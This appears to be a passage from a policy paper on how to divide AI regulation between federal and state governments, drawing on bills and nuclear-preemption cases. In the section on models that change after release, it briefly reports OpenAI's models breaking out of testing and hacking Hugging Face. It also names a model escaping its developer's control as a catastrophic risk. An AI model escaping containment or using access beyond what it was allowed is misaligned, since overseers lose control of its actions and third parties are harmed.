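The argument about training runs supports only the ban on regulating development. The other limits would reduce the states' authority over use, which a development-use split is supposed to protect. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* uses pricing as an example. A shop may lawfully set its own prices, but if competitors feed their private data into one pricing algorithm, the software can coordinate their prices faster than antitrust law was designed to handle. A state that wanted a special rule for such software would have to show that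 the rule's burden was not "undue."

Courts would have little to guide them on that question. According to Just Security, the phrase comes from constitutional cases about interstate commerce, in which judges weigh a state law's burdens against its local benefits. The White House proposal does not mention local benefits. In some cases, the proposal would also leave a state with nobody to punish. If a swindler abroad uses a model to defraud retirees in Ohio, the developer may be the only company involved that Ohio can reach.

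The administration offered few federal rules in return. It recommended requiring AI companies to protect children, with measures such as age checks and features that reduce the risk of self-harm, but it opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules.

### Section 121 of GAAIA

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drew the line more exactly in GAAIA, which they released on June 4, 2026. Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The reach of that clause depends on three definitions:

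- A model is "the set of parameter values or weights" that a machine-learning process has calculated from training data.
- Development is what a developer does with a model before deployment. It includes choosing training objectives, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for deployment.
- To deploy a model is to make it "available for use, copying, or combination with other software."

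Section 121 exempts state laws on anything that happens "upon or after" deployment, including rules for products and services built from a model. It also exempts generally applicable laws and existing common-law remedies. The ban on state law would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

Bullock called this preemption sweeping. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the technology-policy newsletter Out of Control, argues that he overlooked the word "model." A chatbot or hiring tool is a system, which contains a model along with instructions, filters and an interface. Only a few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of thousands of AI systems appear every year, and most state AI laws concern the systems.

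The newsletter is right that the text is narrower than a ban on regulating "AI development," but it is unclear how courts would read it. According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so judges would have no direct precedent on whether the phrase covers a law that never mentions training but forces companies to change how they train models. The two sides therefore disagree about which current laws GAAIA would displace.

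Section 121's ban on state law also covers "any" model, although GAAIA's safety duties apply only to frontier developers. A state could not tell a small company how to train a model that screens job applicants, and GAAIA has no federal rule to replace the state's. The main federal duties, on transparency and audits, would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would have to legislate again to keep either those duties or the ban on state law.

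### Where the two splits disagree

Many laws would fall to the same level of government under either split. SB 53 concerns both model development and catastrophic risk, so either split would put its subject under federal control. Either would also let Illinois require employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring.

California's AB 2013 shows the difference. It requires developers to post summaries of their training data, which can help an artist find out whether a company used her work. The law's purpose is not to prevent mass death, so California could keep it under a nuclear-style split. But training data is part of model development, and Trahan's office confirmed that GAAIA would preempt the law, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

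Suppose that Ohio bans companies from deploying any model that gives real help with a biological weapon. A nuclear-style split would displace the ban because the ban addresses a catastrophic risk. Under GAAIA, Ohio could defend it as a rule about deployment. The developer would answer that it cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a model for Ohio alone. It would also argue that the ban really governs its decision about whether the model is safe enough to deploy, which section 121 counts as development. A court could reasonably side with either.

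If Ohio won, the development-use split would leave a state in charge of the risk that the split's supporters most want the federal government to handle. Frazier gives AI-assisted bioweapons as an example of a danger that calls for exclusive federal authority.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that opposed the draft, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that many of the problems the split assigns to the states originate in training. It points out that a business that only deploys a model cannot see the training data or change the weights, so, in its view, only the developer can correct a model that encourages self-harm or favors one race in hiring.

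ARI overstates this. As *Out of Control* replies, the operator of a chatbot can filter its answers, rewrite its instructions, refer users in crisis to a person and give parents controls, all without changing the model's weights. These measures may not work as well as better training, but a state can require them.

ARI's point about evidence is harder to answer. Most systems that discriminate do so by accident, and the records that would reveal the cause often belong to the developer. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law and demand those records in court. But under GAAIA a state probably could not require developers to test their training data for bias and publish the results before anyone was rejected.

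### What counts as a generally applicable law

All three proposals exempt laws of general applicability from preemption, meaning roughly those that do not single out AI, such as ordinary negligence law. SB 53 would not qualify. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) found little agreement among experts on less clear cases and no court decision that helps much.

One of Bullock's examples is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects musicians from people who copy their voices without permission. Its text is general and covers copying by any technology, but Tennessee passed it because AI had made convincing imitations easy. A court would probably let the law stand if it looked only at the text, but might not if it asked why legislators passed it. Bullock also raises the case of an old law written without AI in mind that burdens AI more than other technologies.

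Just Security identifies a similar problem with laws that require bias audits for automated hiring tools. These laws rest on the principle that employers may not discriminate, which applies to everyone, but the audit requirement applies only to software. Whether such a law is "generally applicable" depends on whether a judge considers the principle or the audit requirement, and the White House framework does not specify which to consider.

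The framework is also unclear about which child protection laws it would preserve. It would keep generally applicable laws, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers." The "particular laws" might include a statute written only for companion chatbots, such as California's SB 243, or they might be limited to laws that apply to everyone, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material, which the framework gives as an example elsewhere. *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), a law firm commentary in National Law Review, reads the exception broadly, and Just Security reads it narrowly.

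This uncertainty would do more damage under the White House framework than under GAAIA. GAAIA separately protects state laws on deployment and use, so a chatbot statute could survive even if a court thought that it singled out AI. Under the framework, a state that wants to regulate the use of AI may be able to rely only on the exception for general laws.

Just Security also doubts that general laws can adequately replace AI-specific ones. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, developers have argued that product liability law does not cover chatbots because they are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy. If courts accept those arguments, a state would need an AI-specific law to fill the gap, and the framework might not allow it to pass one.

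### Models that change after release

Dividing regulation between development and use assumes that development ends before use begins. Just Security objects that this will be less and less true of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that collects data and fine-tunes itself while working for a customer is being developed and used at the same time, so courts would have to decide which government may regulate it.

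Legislators can reduce the problem by defining when deployment occurs, as California did in SB 53. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. GAAIA's definition is similar, although section 121 omits the exception for testers. A judge would then need to determine only the date of deployment. State law could govern what an agent does after that date, even if the agent is still learning.

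GAAIA's definition of a model also helps separate development from use. Many agents adapt by saving notes or revising their own instructions, without changing the model's weights. Under GAAIA's definition, the model has not changed, so no new development has taken place.

Agents that do change their weights remain difficult, because a court cannot tell from a deployment date when an altered model becomes a new one. Under section 121, anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the fine-tuned version. Suppose a company's agent serves customers during the day and updates its weights every night. The company could claim that it is developing a new model each night, an activity no state may regulate. The state could reply that the company deployed the model months ago.

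The EU's AI Act can treat a business that significantly modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's duties. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) described fine-tuning as perhaps the most contentious issue in deciding which role a business has under the Act. Congress could treat later changes as part of the original deployment or specify how large a change creates a new model, but Section 121 does neither.

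A clear date would also leave states unable to act on dangers that arise before it. OpenAI's models broke out of testing before they hacked Hugging Face. A state rule on containing models during tests would regulate development, so GAAIA would probably have displaced it.

### Who supported GAAIA and who rejected it

GAAIA's sponsors defended it by arguing that advanced AI is a single national product. In an op-ed quoted by DLA Piper, they wrote that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50." Trahan had previously resisted preemption, but Bullock reports that she changed her mind after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability.

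Two Republicans and two Democrats joined the sponsors in releasing the draft. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, feared that 50 different state laws would make American companies fall behind China's, and she approved of leaving states free to protect children. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was more cautious, calling the draft an encouraging first step that would not solve every problem and asking to hear from the people it affected (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

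The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. ARI had begun advertising against preemption in Trahan's home state before she published the text. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, complained that the bill would turn a minimum level of protection into a maximum. State lawmakers feared losing their power to respond to AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

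Some critics liked the federal safety rules but objected to the preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts," and that states had already done more for children and consumers. Bullock worried most about laws that states had not yet passed. He expected the dangers of AI to become harder to deny during the three years of preemption, when states would be unable to respond with new rules on development.

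The *Washington Examiner*'s "The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill" (2026) reports objections from the left and right. Texas Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter." The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union jointly called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry that would block responsible state laws. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the federal rules would mean much without federal employees to enforce them.

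The industry also had reservations. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but thought the audits and data-sharing requirements might expose trade secrets. The White House was another obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported on the day of the release that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

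In July, Obernolte and Trahan dropped section 121's general ban on state regulation of model development when they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act.

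## The case for a federal minimum and for dividing authority step by step

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act under which states could keep any frontier safety standard stronger than the federal one. Her June draft would have stopped states from regulating model development altogether. The new version sets a federal minimum, which many advocacy groups prefer to exclusive federal control. Some researchers oppose exclusive control for a different reason, arguing that nobody can yet know which parts of AI regulation should be federal. They say Congress should divide authority piece by piece as it finds out.

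### Reasons for a federal minimum

The simplest argument for a minimum is that states have acted and Congress has not. All three frontier safety laws passed after the House approved the ten-year moratorium, which would probably have made the laws unenforceable. The original FRONTIER Act also borrowed heavily from the states' work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the states as laboratories testing different approaches, but adds that they disagree about definitions and scope.

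That record is a good reason for Congress not to override state laws before it has written its own, but a weaker reason to let states go further once a federal law exists. The fear of a weak federal rule is more directly relevant to that question. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for a "strong floor" that states could build on. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards," they wrote.

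A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn illustrates the worry. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes Politico's account of it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk that met the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would preempt some state AI laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could forestall stronger rules later. Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible policies it had advocated openly since June.

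Preemption does not always weaken rules. In the late 1980s many states were considering laws on nutrition labels, and food companies lobbied Congress to override them. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), reports that state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded with tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Opponents of a federal ceiling on AI rules are therefore predicting that Congress would make a worse deal this time. Anthropic's draft is only one company's proposal.

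Supporters of a federal minimum also want more than one regulator, in case one fails. A federal agency may lack staff, or its leaders may have other priorities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough people and tools to finish its evaluations on time. If it fell behind, a state with its own law could still act.

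A second regulator helps only if it can notice what the first one missed. Two agencies that read the same company documents may well overlook the same problem, and Bullock doubts that a state like Illinois can run a complex technical program. A federal minimum also lets states tighten a federal rule that is too lax, but it offers no remedy when a state's rule is needlessly strict. Other states can't loosen that rule, so Congress would have to pass another law.

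### The bills of November and December 2026

Trahan's revised bill would override a state standard only if it were weaker than the federal one. A new office in the Commerce Department would oversee frontier developers, and federal officials could order them to correct problems. This is a large change from June, when a document from her office listed the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as ones that GAAIA would "federalize," as Roll Call reported. The revised bill also gives up the uniformity that supporters of the July version valued. In Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Peters praised that version for replacing a patchwork with "clear, uniform" standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking.

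On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) released an outline of another bill. Their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. It would also establish civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy said that it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own," according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

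The SAFE AI Act is more demanding than the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before each release but would rely on outside organizations for testing. The FRONTIER Act would also use outside organizations, but it contains no binding safety standards. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable."

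Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. With a federal minimum, state laws could stay in force in the meantime. If Congress instead made the field exclusively federal, it would have to delay preemption by the same 18 months or leave a period when neither state nor federal safety rules applied.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published a full discussion draft on December 2, as Targeted News Service reported. Trahan released only a section-by-section summary on November 19 and promised the full text later, but it does not seem to have appeared by December 4. Courts would apply the exact words of a preemption clause, so readers cannot tell from a summary which state laws would remain in force.

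Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which AI bills get hearings and votes, so a broad ban on state laws is unlikely to advance. A federal minimum will have a better chance, but its sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and will probably need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. President Trump, whose administration has opposed creating a new AI regulator, could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

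### Two states with incompatible audits

When state laws differ by a number, the stronger one is easy to identify. Many of the current differences between the New York, Illinois and California laws are numerical. For example, a developer that reports an ordinary critical incident within 72 hours meets the deadline in New York and Illinois and the longer one in California. Complying with several strict rules at once may be expensive, but a company can usually do it by following the strictest rule on each point.

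Audit requirements can be harder to rank. Illinois will require developers to give a private auditor the unredacted documents the auditor needs for the yearly audit. Suppose New York passes an audit law that requires state employees to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons. Because the results might help a terrorist, the law bars the developer from showing them to any private party. If the Illinois auditor asks for the results to check whether the developer followed its safety framework, the developer will break New York's law by handing them over and Illinois's by refusing.

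New York's audit would examine the model more closely, while Illinois's would examine the company's conduct over a whole year, so neither is plainly stricter. Members of Congress also disagree about how audits should work. The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, and the other two bills would use outside organizations.

A federal minimum would not resolve a conflict between two states' audit requirements, because each state's law would have to meet the federal standard but would not have to be compatible with other states' laws. If both states' requirements went beyond the federal one, both would remain in force. The developer could leave one of the states or go to court.

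It would have a precedent in *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards. But the trial court had found that curved mudguards were no safer than straight ones. New York could make a much better case for its secrecy rule, and the litigation might take years.

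Congress could avoid some of this by naming an official to decide which state laws are stronger. But if the Commerce Department decided, a secretary who disliked state regulation could find that New York's audit was weaker than the federal one and should be preempted. If courts decided, judges with no technical staff would have to compare two methods of testing AI models.

### California's car standards

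Congress faced a similar problem with air pollution from cars. California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Car companies opposed the limits and, once they were in place, argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to copy. The companies asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits.

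Congress authorized federal vehicle emission standards in 1965. Two years later it overrode state standards but let California apply for a waiver to keep its own. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the auto industry had adapted to two standards, but not to more.

The difficulty with the word "stronger" remained under the waiver. The 1967 law allowed California to have standards "more stringent" than the federal ones, which made it hard for the state to set one limit tighter than the federal one and another looser. In 1977 Congress changed the test to require only that California's standards protect the public at least as well as the federal ones "in the aggregate." California could then accept a looser limit on carbon monoxide in return for a tighter one on nitrogen oxides. Congress also let other states copy California's standards, but not write a third set.

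An AI law could work the same way. Illinois could apply for a waiver to keep its audit, and New York could adopt either the Illinois audit or the federal one. A developer would never face more than two kinds of audit, and the waiver could require that a developer be able to comply with both. A federal official would judge whether the Illinois program as a whole protected the public at least as well as the federal program.

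But the federal government can later revoke a state's waiver. In June 2025, Congress and President Trump revoked the waiver for California's plan to phase out sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035.

### When one state sets national policy

A waiver also gives one state influence over people who cannot vote there. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. People in Ohio may welcome that influence if it makes models more secure, but not if it makes them less useful.

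Congress has stopped a state from setting national policy before. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. No other state had such a requirement in force. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labeling rules and replaced them with a far weaker standard, which let companies put the information behind a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

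Fu and Phillips-Robins use the Vermont case to argue that Congress should override a single state's unusual law only if the law is also flawed and has a real prospect of becoming the national standard. They think Vermont's rule met both conditions. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse people. Connecticut and Maine had passed labeling laws that would take effect once enough other states passed their own, and about half the states had proposals pending.

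The study appeared in September 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53. Its best candidate for an outlier was Colorado's AI Act, which no other state had copied and Colorado has since weakened. The three frontier safety laws are harder to call outliers because they have much in common with one another, although the Illinois audit provision is unusual for now.

According to the study, a good time for Congress to act is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. That time is closer than it was in 2025, but the three states' laws conflict much less than car companies feared emissions rules would.

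### Electricity and Bullock's four rules

On emissions and food labels, Congress responded to existing state laws. Bullock argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress has to work this way because nobody can foresee how a new technology will develop. Electricity is one of his main examples.

In the 1880s, when electricity first reached American homes, it came as direct current from a power plant a few miles away at most, and it was regulated mostly by cities. Alternating current then allowed companies to send power much farther, and states began to take over regulation in 1907. But the Constitution limited their authority over power sold across state lines. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that Rhode Island could not regulate the price at which a local company sold power to a utility in Massachusetts. Massachusetts could not regulate the price either, so it went unregulated.

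Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. A legislator dividing authority over electricity in the 1880s would have had no reason to mention interstate wholesale sales, because companies could not yet send power that far.

Bullock sees the same back-and-forth process in the history of aviation, railroads, telecommunications, nuclear power and the internet. He proposes four rules for AI:

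1. **Match preemption to the federal policy that comes with it.** A bill that protects whistleblowers and requires transparency could displace state laws on those two subjects, but not state laws on self-driving cars.
2. **Displace narrow categories of state law that Congress understands.** Bullock thinks that Ball's draft statute does this better than most proposals, although its "mental health" category would also sweep in harmless local laws.
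3. **Leave a subject unregulated only by deliberate choice.** Congress made such a choice about airline fares in 1978. It should not ban state laws now and promise federal ones later.
4. **Leave room to change the division.** Preemption should follow a federal decision about how to regulate, and a short time limit would let Congress revise it.

The third rule responds to the 2025 moratorium. Banning state AI laws would have given Congress less reason to write its own, and nobody would have learned which state rules worked. Fu and Phillips-Robins also argue that the Constitution does not allow Congress to simply forbid states to legislate without regulating private companies itself. The Supreme Court set that limit in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting. But the limit is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because the Court treated a federal right to do business free of certain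 state rules as regulation of private companies.

The first rule, which Bullock says could be close to one-to-one preemption, differs from a federal minimum. If Congress required a yearly audit, a minimum would let Illinois keep a stricter one. One-to-one preemption would end the Illinois audit but leave the state's whistleblower protections in place, unless the federal law included its own. A company would no longer face two incompatible audits, but Illinois could not require a stricter one if the federal audit proved weak.

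Bullock accepts that in an ideal world the federal government would do most of the regulating of frontier development, because such development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. But he objects to settling the division before Congress knows what it wants to regulate.

### Whether AI leaves time for gradual adjustment

About fifty years passed between the first electric homes and the Federal Power Act. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, adjustment at that speed would come too late. Gradual adjustment also relies on learning from mistakes. This works for electricity prices, which a state can correct the next year, but not for irreversible harms such as a pandemic that someone used an AI model to start.

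Congress has sometimes moved much faster than it did with electricity. It overrode state emissions rules within several years of California's first limits, and Vermont's labeling law within weeks. But the Vermont case is a poor guide to frontier safety, because Congress only had to replace one labeling rule with a weaker one. A federal regulator for frontier models would have to hire people who can test them.

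Bullock argues that preemption should be short because AI changes quickly. In November 2025, he pointed out that ChatGPT had not been released three years earlier. A division of authority written then might not have covered companion chatbots or AI agents that can hack companies. He suspects that even three years of preemption is too long and suggests two. The drawback is uncertainty for companies, which might barely have adapted to the federal rules before states could write their own again.

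Congress could divide authority gradually without delaying safety rules. It could impose federal duties on developers now and decide later which state laws to displace, and all three of the recent bills would allow that. The drawback is that companies would have to follow both federal and state rules until Congress decided.

Nuclear power fits Bullock's account less well than electricity does. Congress separated radiation hazards from other state concerns in 1959, when the country had only a handful of power reactors, and that division is still in the statute. Supporters of a nuclear-style split can therefore cite this as a case where Congress divided authority early over a technology it considered exceptionally dangerous. Bullock could reply that the statute left much of the division unsettled, because courts have had to decide ever since which state laws are really about radiation.

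## How courts decide whether a state law is a nuclear safety law

Judges have used three tests to decide whether a state law is a nuclear safety law. Under a purpose test, they ask why the state passed the law. Under an activity test, they ask what conduct the law regulates, whatever the reason for it. Under an effect test, they ask how directly and substantially the law changes a nuclear company's decisions about radiation safety.

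The three tests often give the same answer. A state that orders a reactor to release less radiation in order to prevent cancer fails all three. Cases are difficult when a state restricts something radioactive for an economic reason, as California did in *Pacific Gas*, or restricts something harmless to prevent a later radiation hazard.

### Minnesota's limits on radioactive releases

In the late 1960s the utility Northern States Power was building a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, on the Mississippi River upstream of Minneapolis. Every reactor releases small amounts of radioactive gas and liquid in normal operation, and the Atomic Energy Commission limited these releases. Minnesota's pollution agency gave the company a waste permit with much lower limits. The company sued, arguing that only the Commission could set such limits.

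Minnesota treated the federal limits as a minimum, answering that the company could obey both sets of limits by following the stricter one. Two of the three appeals judges disagreed in *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971). They relied on subsection (c) of the 1959 amendment, which reserves the "construction and operation" of reactors to the Commission. A reactor cannot operate without releasing something, so they considered a limit on releases to be a rule about operation. They also inferred from subsection (k) that states may not regulate to protect people from radiation.

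The judges also had a practical reason for their ruling. Congress wanted the Commission both to protect the public and to encourage nuclear power, and a very cautious state could upset that balance by setting limits that no reactor could meet. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without an opinion, which bound lower courts to the result but not to the reasoning.

Nobody doubted Minnesota's motive, so a purpose test would have produced the same result. The case matters for the activity test because the judges had to decide what "operation" includes, and they read the term broadly. Congress partly reversed the outcome in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to let states set stricter limits on radioactive air pollution, but it made no such change for water.

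### A whistleblower's claim for emotional distress

Vera English worked in a laboratory at a General Electric plant in North Carolina that made nuclear fuel. She complained to her managers and to the NRC that her co-workers were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left a uranium spill from an earlier shift on a table and marked it with red tape. It was still there days later, when she showed it to her supervisor. General Electric disciplined her for failing to clean it up and eventually fired her.

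A federal law protects nuclear whistleblowers, but the Labor Department dismissed her complaint under it because she filed too late. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She alleged that General Electric had removed her from the laboratory under guard, given her degrading work and kept her away from her colleagues. The company argued that federal nuclear law displaced her claim.

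In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously let Vera English sue the company under North Carolina's law on emotional distress. That law has nothing to do with radiation, so her claim easily passed the purpose test. But Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a state law can also fall within the field reserved for federal regulation because of its effects. For that to happen, the law must have "some direct and substantial effect" on the decisions that builders or operators of nuclear facilities make about radiological safety levels. District Judge Kenneth Karas quoted this standard in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, a 2025 decision about radioactive water from a closed power plant.

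Blackmun accepted that suits like English's might affect safety, because if retaliation becomes more expensive, a company may respond to complaints by changing its safety practices instead. But he considered this effect too indirect and too small for federal law to preempt the suits. In *Silkwood*, the Court had already let a jury award punitive damages over plutonium contamination, and such awards affect safety more directly.

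Since then lower courts have found that other general laws count as nuclear safety laws. Karas describes two cases. In one, police arrested a man after Duke Energy reported him for flying a glider near its nuclear plant. He sued the company for negligent reporting. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2017, because liability for such reports would affect how a plant responds to possible threats. In the other, a worker alleged that Northern States Power had discriminated against him because it believed he was an alcoholic. Federal rules require nuclear companies to make sure that anyone with unescorted access to a plant is trustworthy. A federal judge in Minnesota held in 2016 that the state's disability law would force the company to choose between paying damages and letting in someone it thought had a drinking problem.

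One way to reconcile these cases is to ask whether the state law penalizes the safety decision itself. The pilot and the worker both challenged a security decision, while English challenged how she was treated after she complained. But General Electric also described its discipline of English as a response to a safety violation, and a judge who accepted that description could have treated her claim like the other two.

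### Washington's cleanup law at Hanford

A law that regulates two hazards is harder to classify by its purpose. The Hanford site in Washington, where the federal government made plutonium for nuclear weapons, holds a lot of "mixed" waste, which contains both radioactive material and toxic chemicals. States may regulate the chemicals under federal hazardous waste law, but the Atomic Energy Act puts the radioactive material under federal control.

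In 2004 Washington's voters passed the Cleanup Priority Act, which barred the federal Energy Department from bringing more waste to Hanford until the department had dealt with the waste already there. The federal government sued. Washington defended the law as an exercise of its power over hazardous chemicals, but nobody can ship the chemicals in mixed waste separately from the radioactive material, so a ban on shipping the mixture also bans shipping the radioactive part.

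The Ninth Circuit struck down the law in *United States v. Manning* (2008). The law's declared aims included protection from radioactive as well as chemical contamination, so Washington could not easily claim a purpose unrelated to radiation. Its effects on the Energy Department were even clearer. According to Karas, the trial judge had identified eight ways the law might directly and substantially affect the department. The judge also considered it significant that the department would have to guess how Washington might apply the law. The appeals court stressed that the department manages nuclear waste nationwide. If Hanford closed to new waste for years, the department would have to change its plans for other sites.

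Under *Manning*, states therefore have little room to regulate mixed waste in ways that control where it goes. Because both tests gave the same result, the case does not settle what happens when a state law has an acceptable purpose but a forbidden effect. New York's dispute with Holtec raised that question directly.

### Three opinions on Virginia's uranium ban

The Supreme Court had a chance to choose among the tests in a case about uranium mining. In the late 1970s prospectors found a large uranium deposit near Coles Hill, Virginia, and the state soon banned uranium mining. Decades later, a company that wanted to mine the deposit sued.

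After miners dig up uranium ore, a mill extracts the uranium and leaves behind radioactive waste called tailings. The NRC regulates milling and tailings but has no authority over mining on private land. The company claimed that Virginia had banned mining because it was worried about milling and tailings, which states may not regulate for radiation safety. The case had not gone to trial, so the courts had to assume that the company was right about the motive. The Trump administration supported the company.

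Virginia won *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) by a 6–3 vote in the U.S. Supreme Court. The nine justices split evenly among three opinions and disagreed about when a judge should examine a legislature's motive.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, relied mainly on the activity the state law regulated. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC power over uranium only after its removal from the ground. Gorsuch read subsection (k) as preserving state powers, not as banning every state law passed out of fear of radiation. He added that the company's interpretation would leave nobody able to regulate the radiation hazards of mining on private land, because the NRC has no such power either.

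Gorsuch then gave broader reasons for not examining motive. Like White in *Pacific Gas*, he doubted that courts could reliably identify a legislature's motive, and he thought that searching for hidden motives would encourage legislators to be less open. If motive mattered, two states could also pass identical laws and get different results. He distinguished *Pacific Gas* because reactor construction, unlike mining, is a federally regulated activity. Close scrutiny of motive might be justified when a state law comes close to intruding on a core federal power, but not when it regulates an activity far removed from that power.

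Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that Virginia could ban mining for any reason. She thought Gorsuch's general warning about motive went well beyond what the case required. In her view, the Court in *Pacific Gas* had properly considered California's reasons because the state was regulating construction. She also rejected the federal government's argument that the mining ban was a pretext for regulating mills and tailings.

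Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, thought the other six had answered the wrong question. Everyone agreed that states could regulate mining safety. The dispute, he wrote, was over whether a state could ban mining to indirectly regulate the safety of milling and tailings. Morgan Lewis (2019), a law firm, quotes his complaint that the lead opinion "sets out to defeat an argument that no one made." The Regulatory Review explains that Roberts relied mainly on *Pacific Gas*. He thought Virginia's motive mattered, just as California's had when it decided whether anyone could build a reactor.

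Ginsburg's group gave Virginia the votes it needed to win but did not endorse Gorsuch's objections to examining motive, so neither group's reasoning had a majority. Six justices agreed that a state's motive is irrelevant when it regulates an activity outside the NRC's authority. They did not settle how closely a judge should look for a hidden motive when the activity is inside that authority. SCOTUSblog concluded that the decision gave "no clear answer" on the proper role of legislative purpose. Gorsuch and Ginsburg also left the effect standard from *English* in place without explaining how it fitted with their reasoning.

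### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

The last of the three reactors at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of Manhattan, closed in 2021. The site's owner, Holtec International, which dismantles closed reactors, planned to treat more than a million gallons of radioactive water and release it into the Hudson River. Treatment cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The plant had released water containing tritium throughout its working life, and the estimated radiation dose from its liquid releases was about a thousandth of the federal limit.

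State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill in February 2023 to ban radioactive discharges into any of the state's waters. His supporting memorandum mentioned drinking water, a possible health risk and harm to property values. In May he and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced a second bill, limited to discharges into the Hudson from plants being dismantled. Their memoranda discussed only economic harm. Governor Hochul signed the second bill that August.

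The law's findings are also economic. The legislature found that discharges could reduce property values and development along the river. The plant had made up for this with economic benefits to those communities while it was running, but the closed plant did not. The legislature also found that Holtec could dispose of the water in other ways. The ban applied only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law," but Holtec still sued in April 2024.

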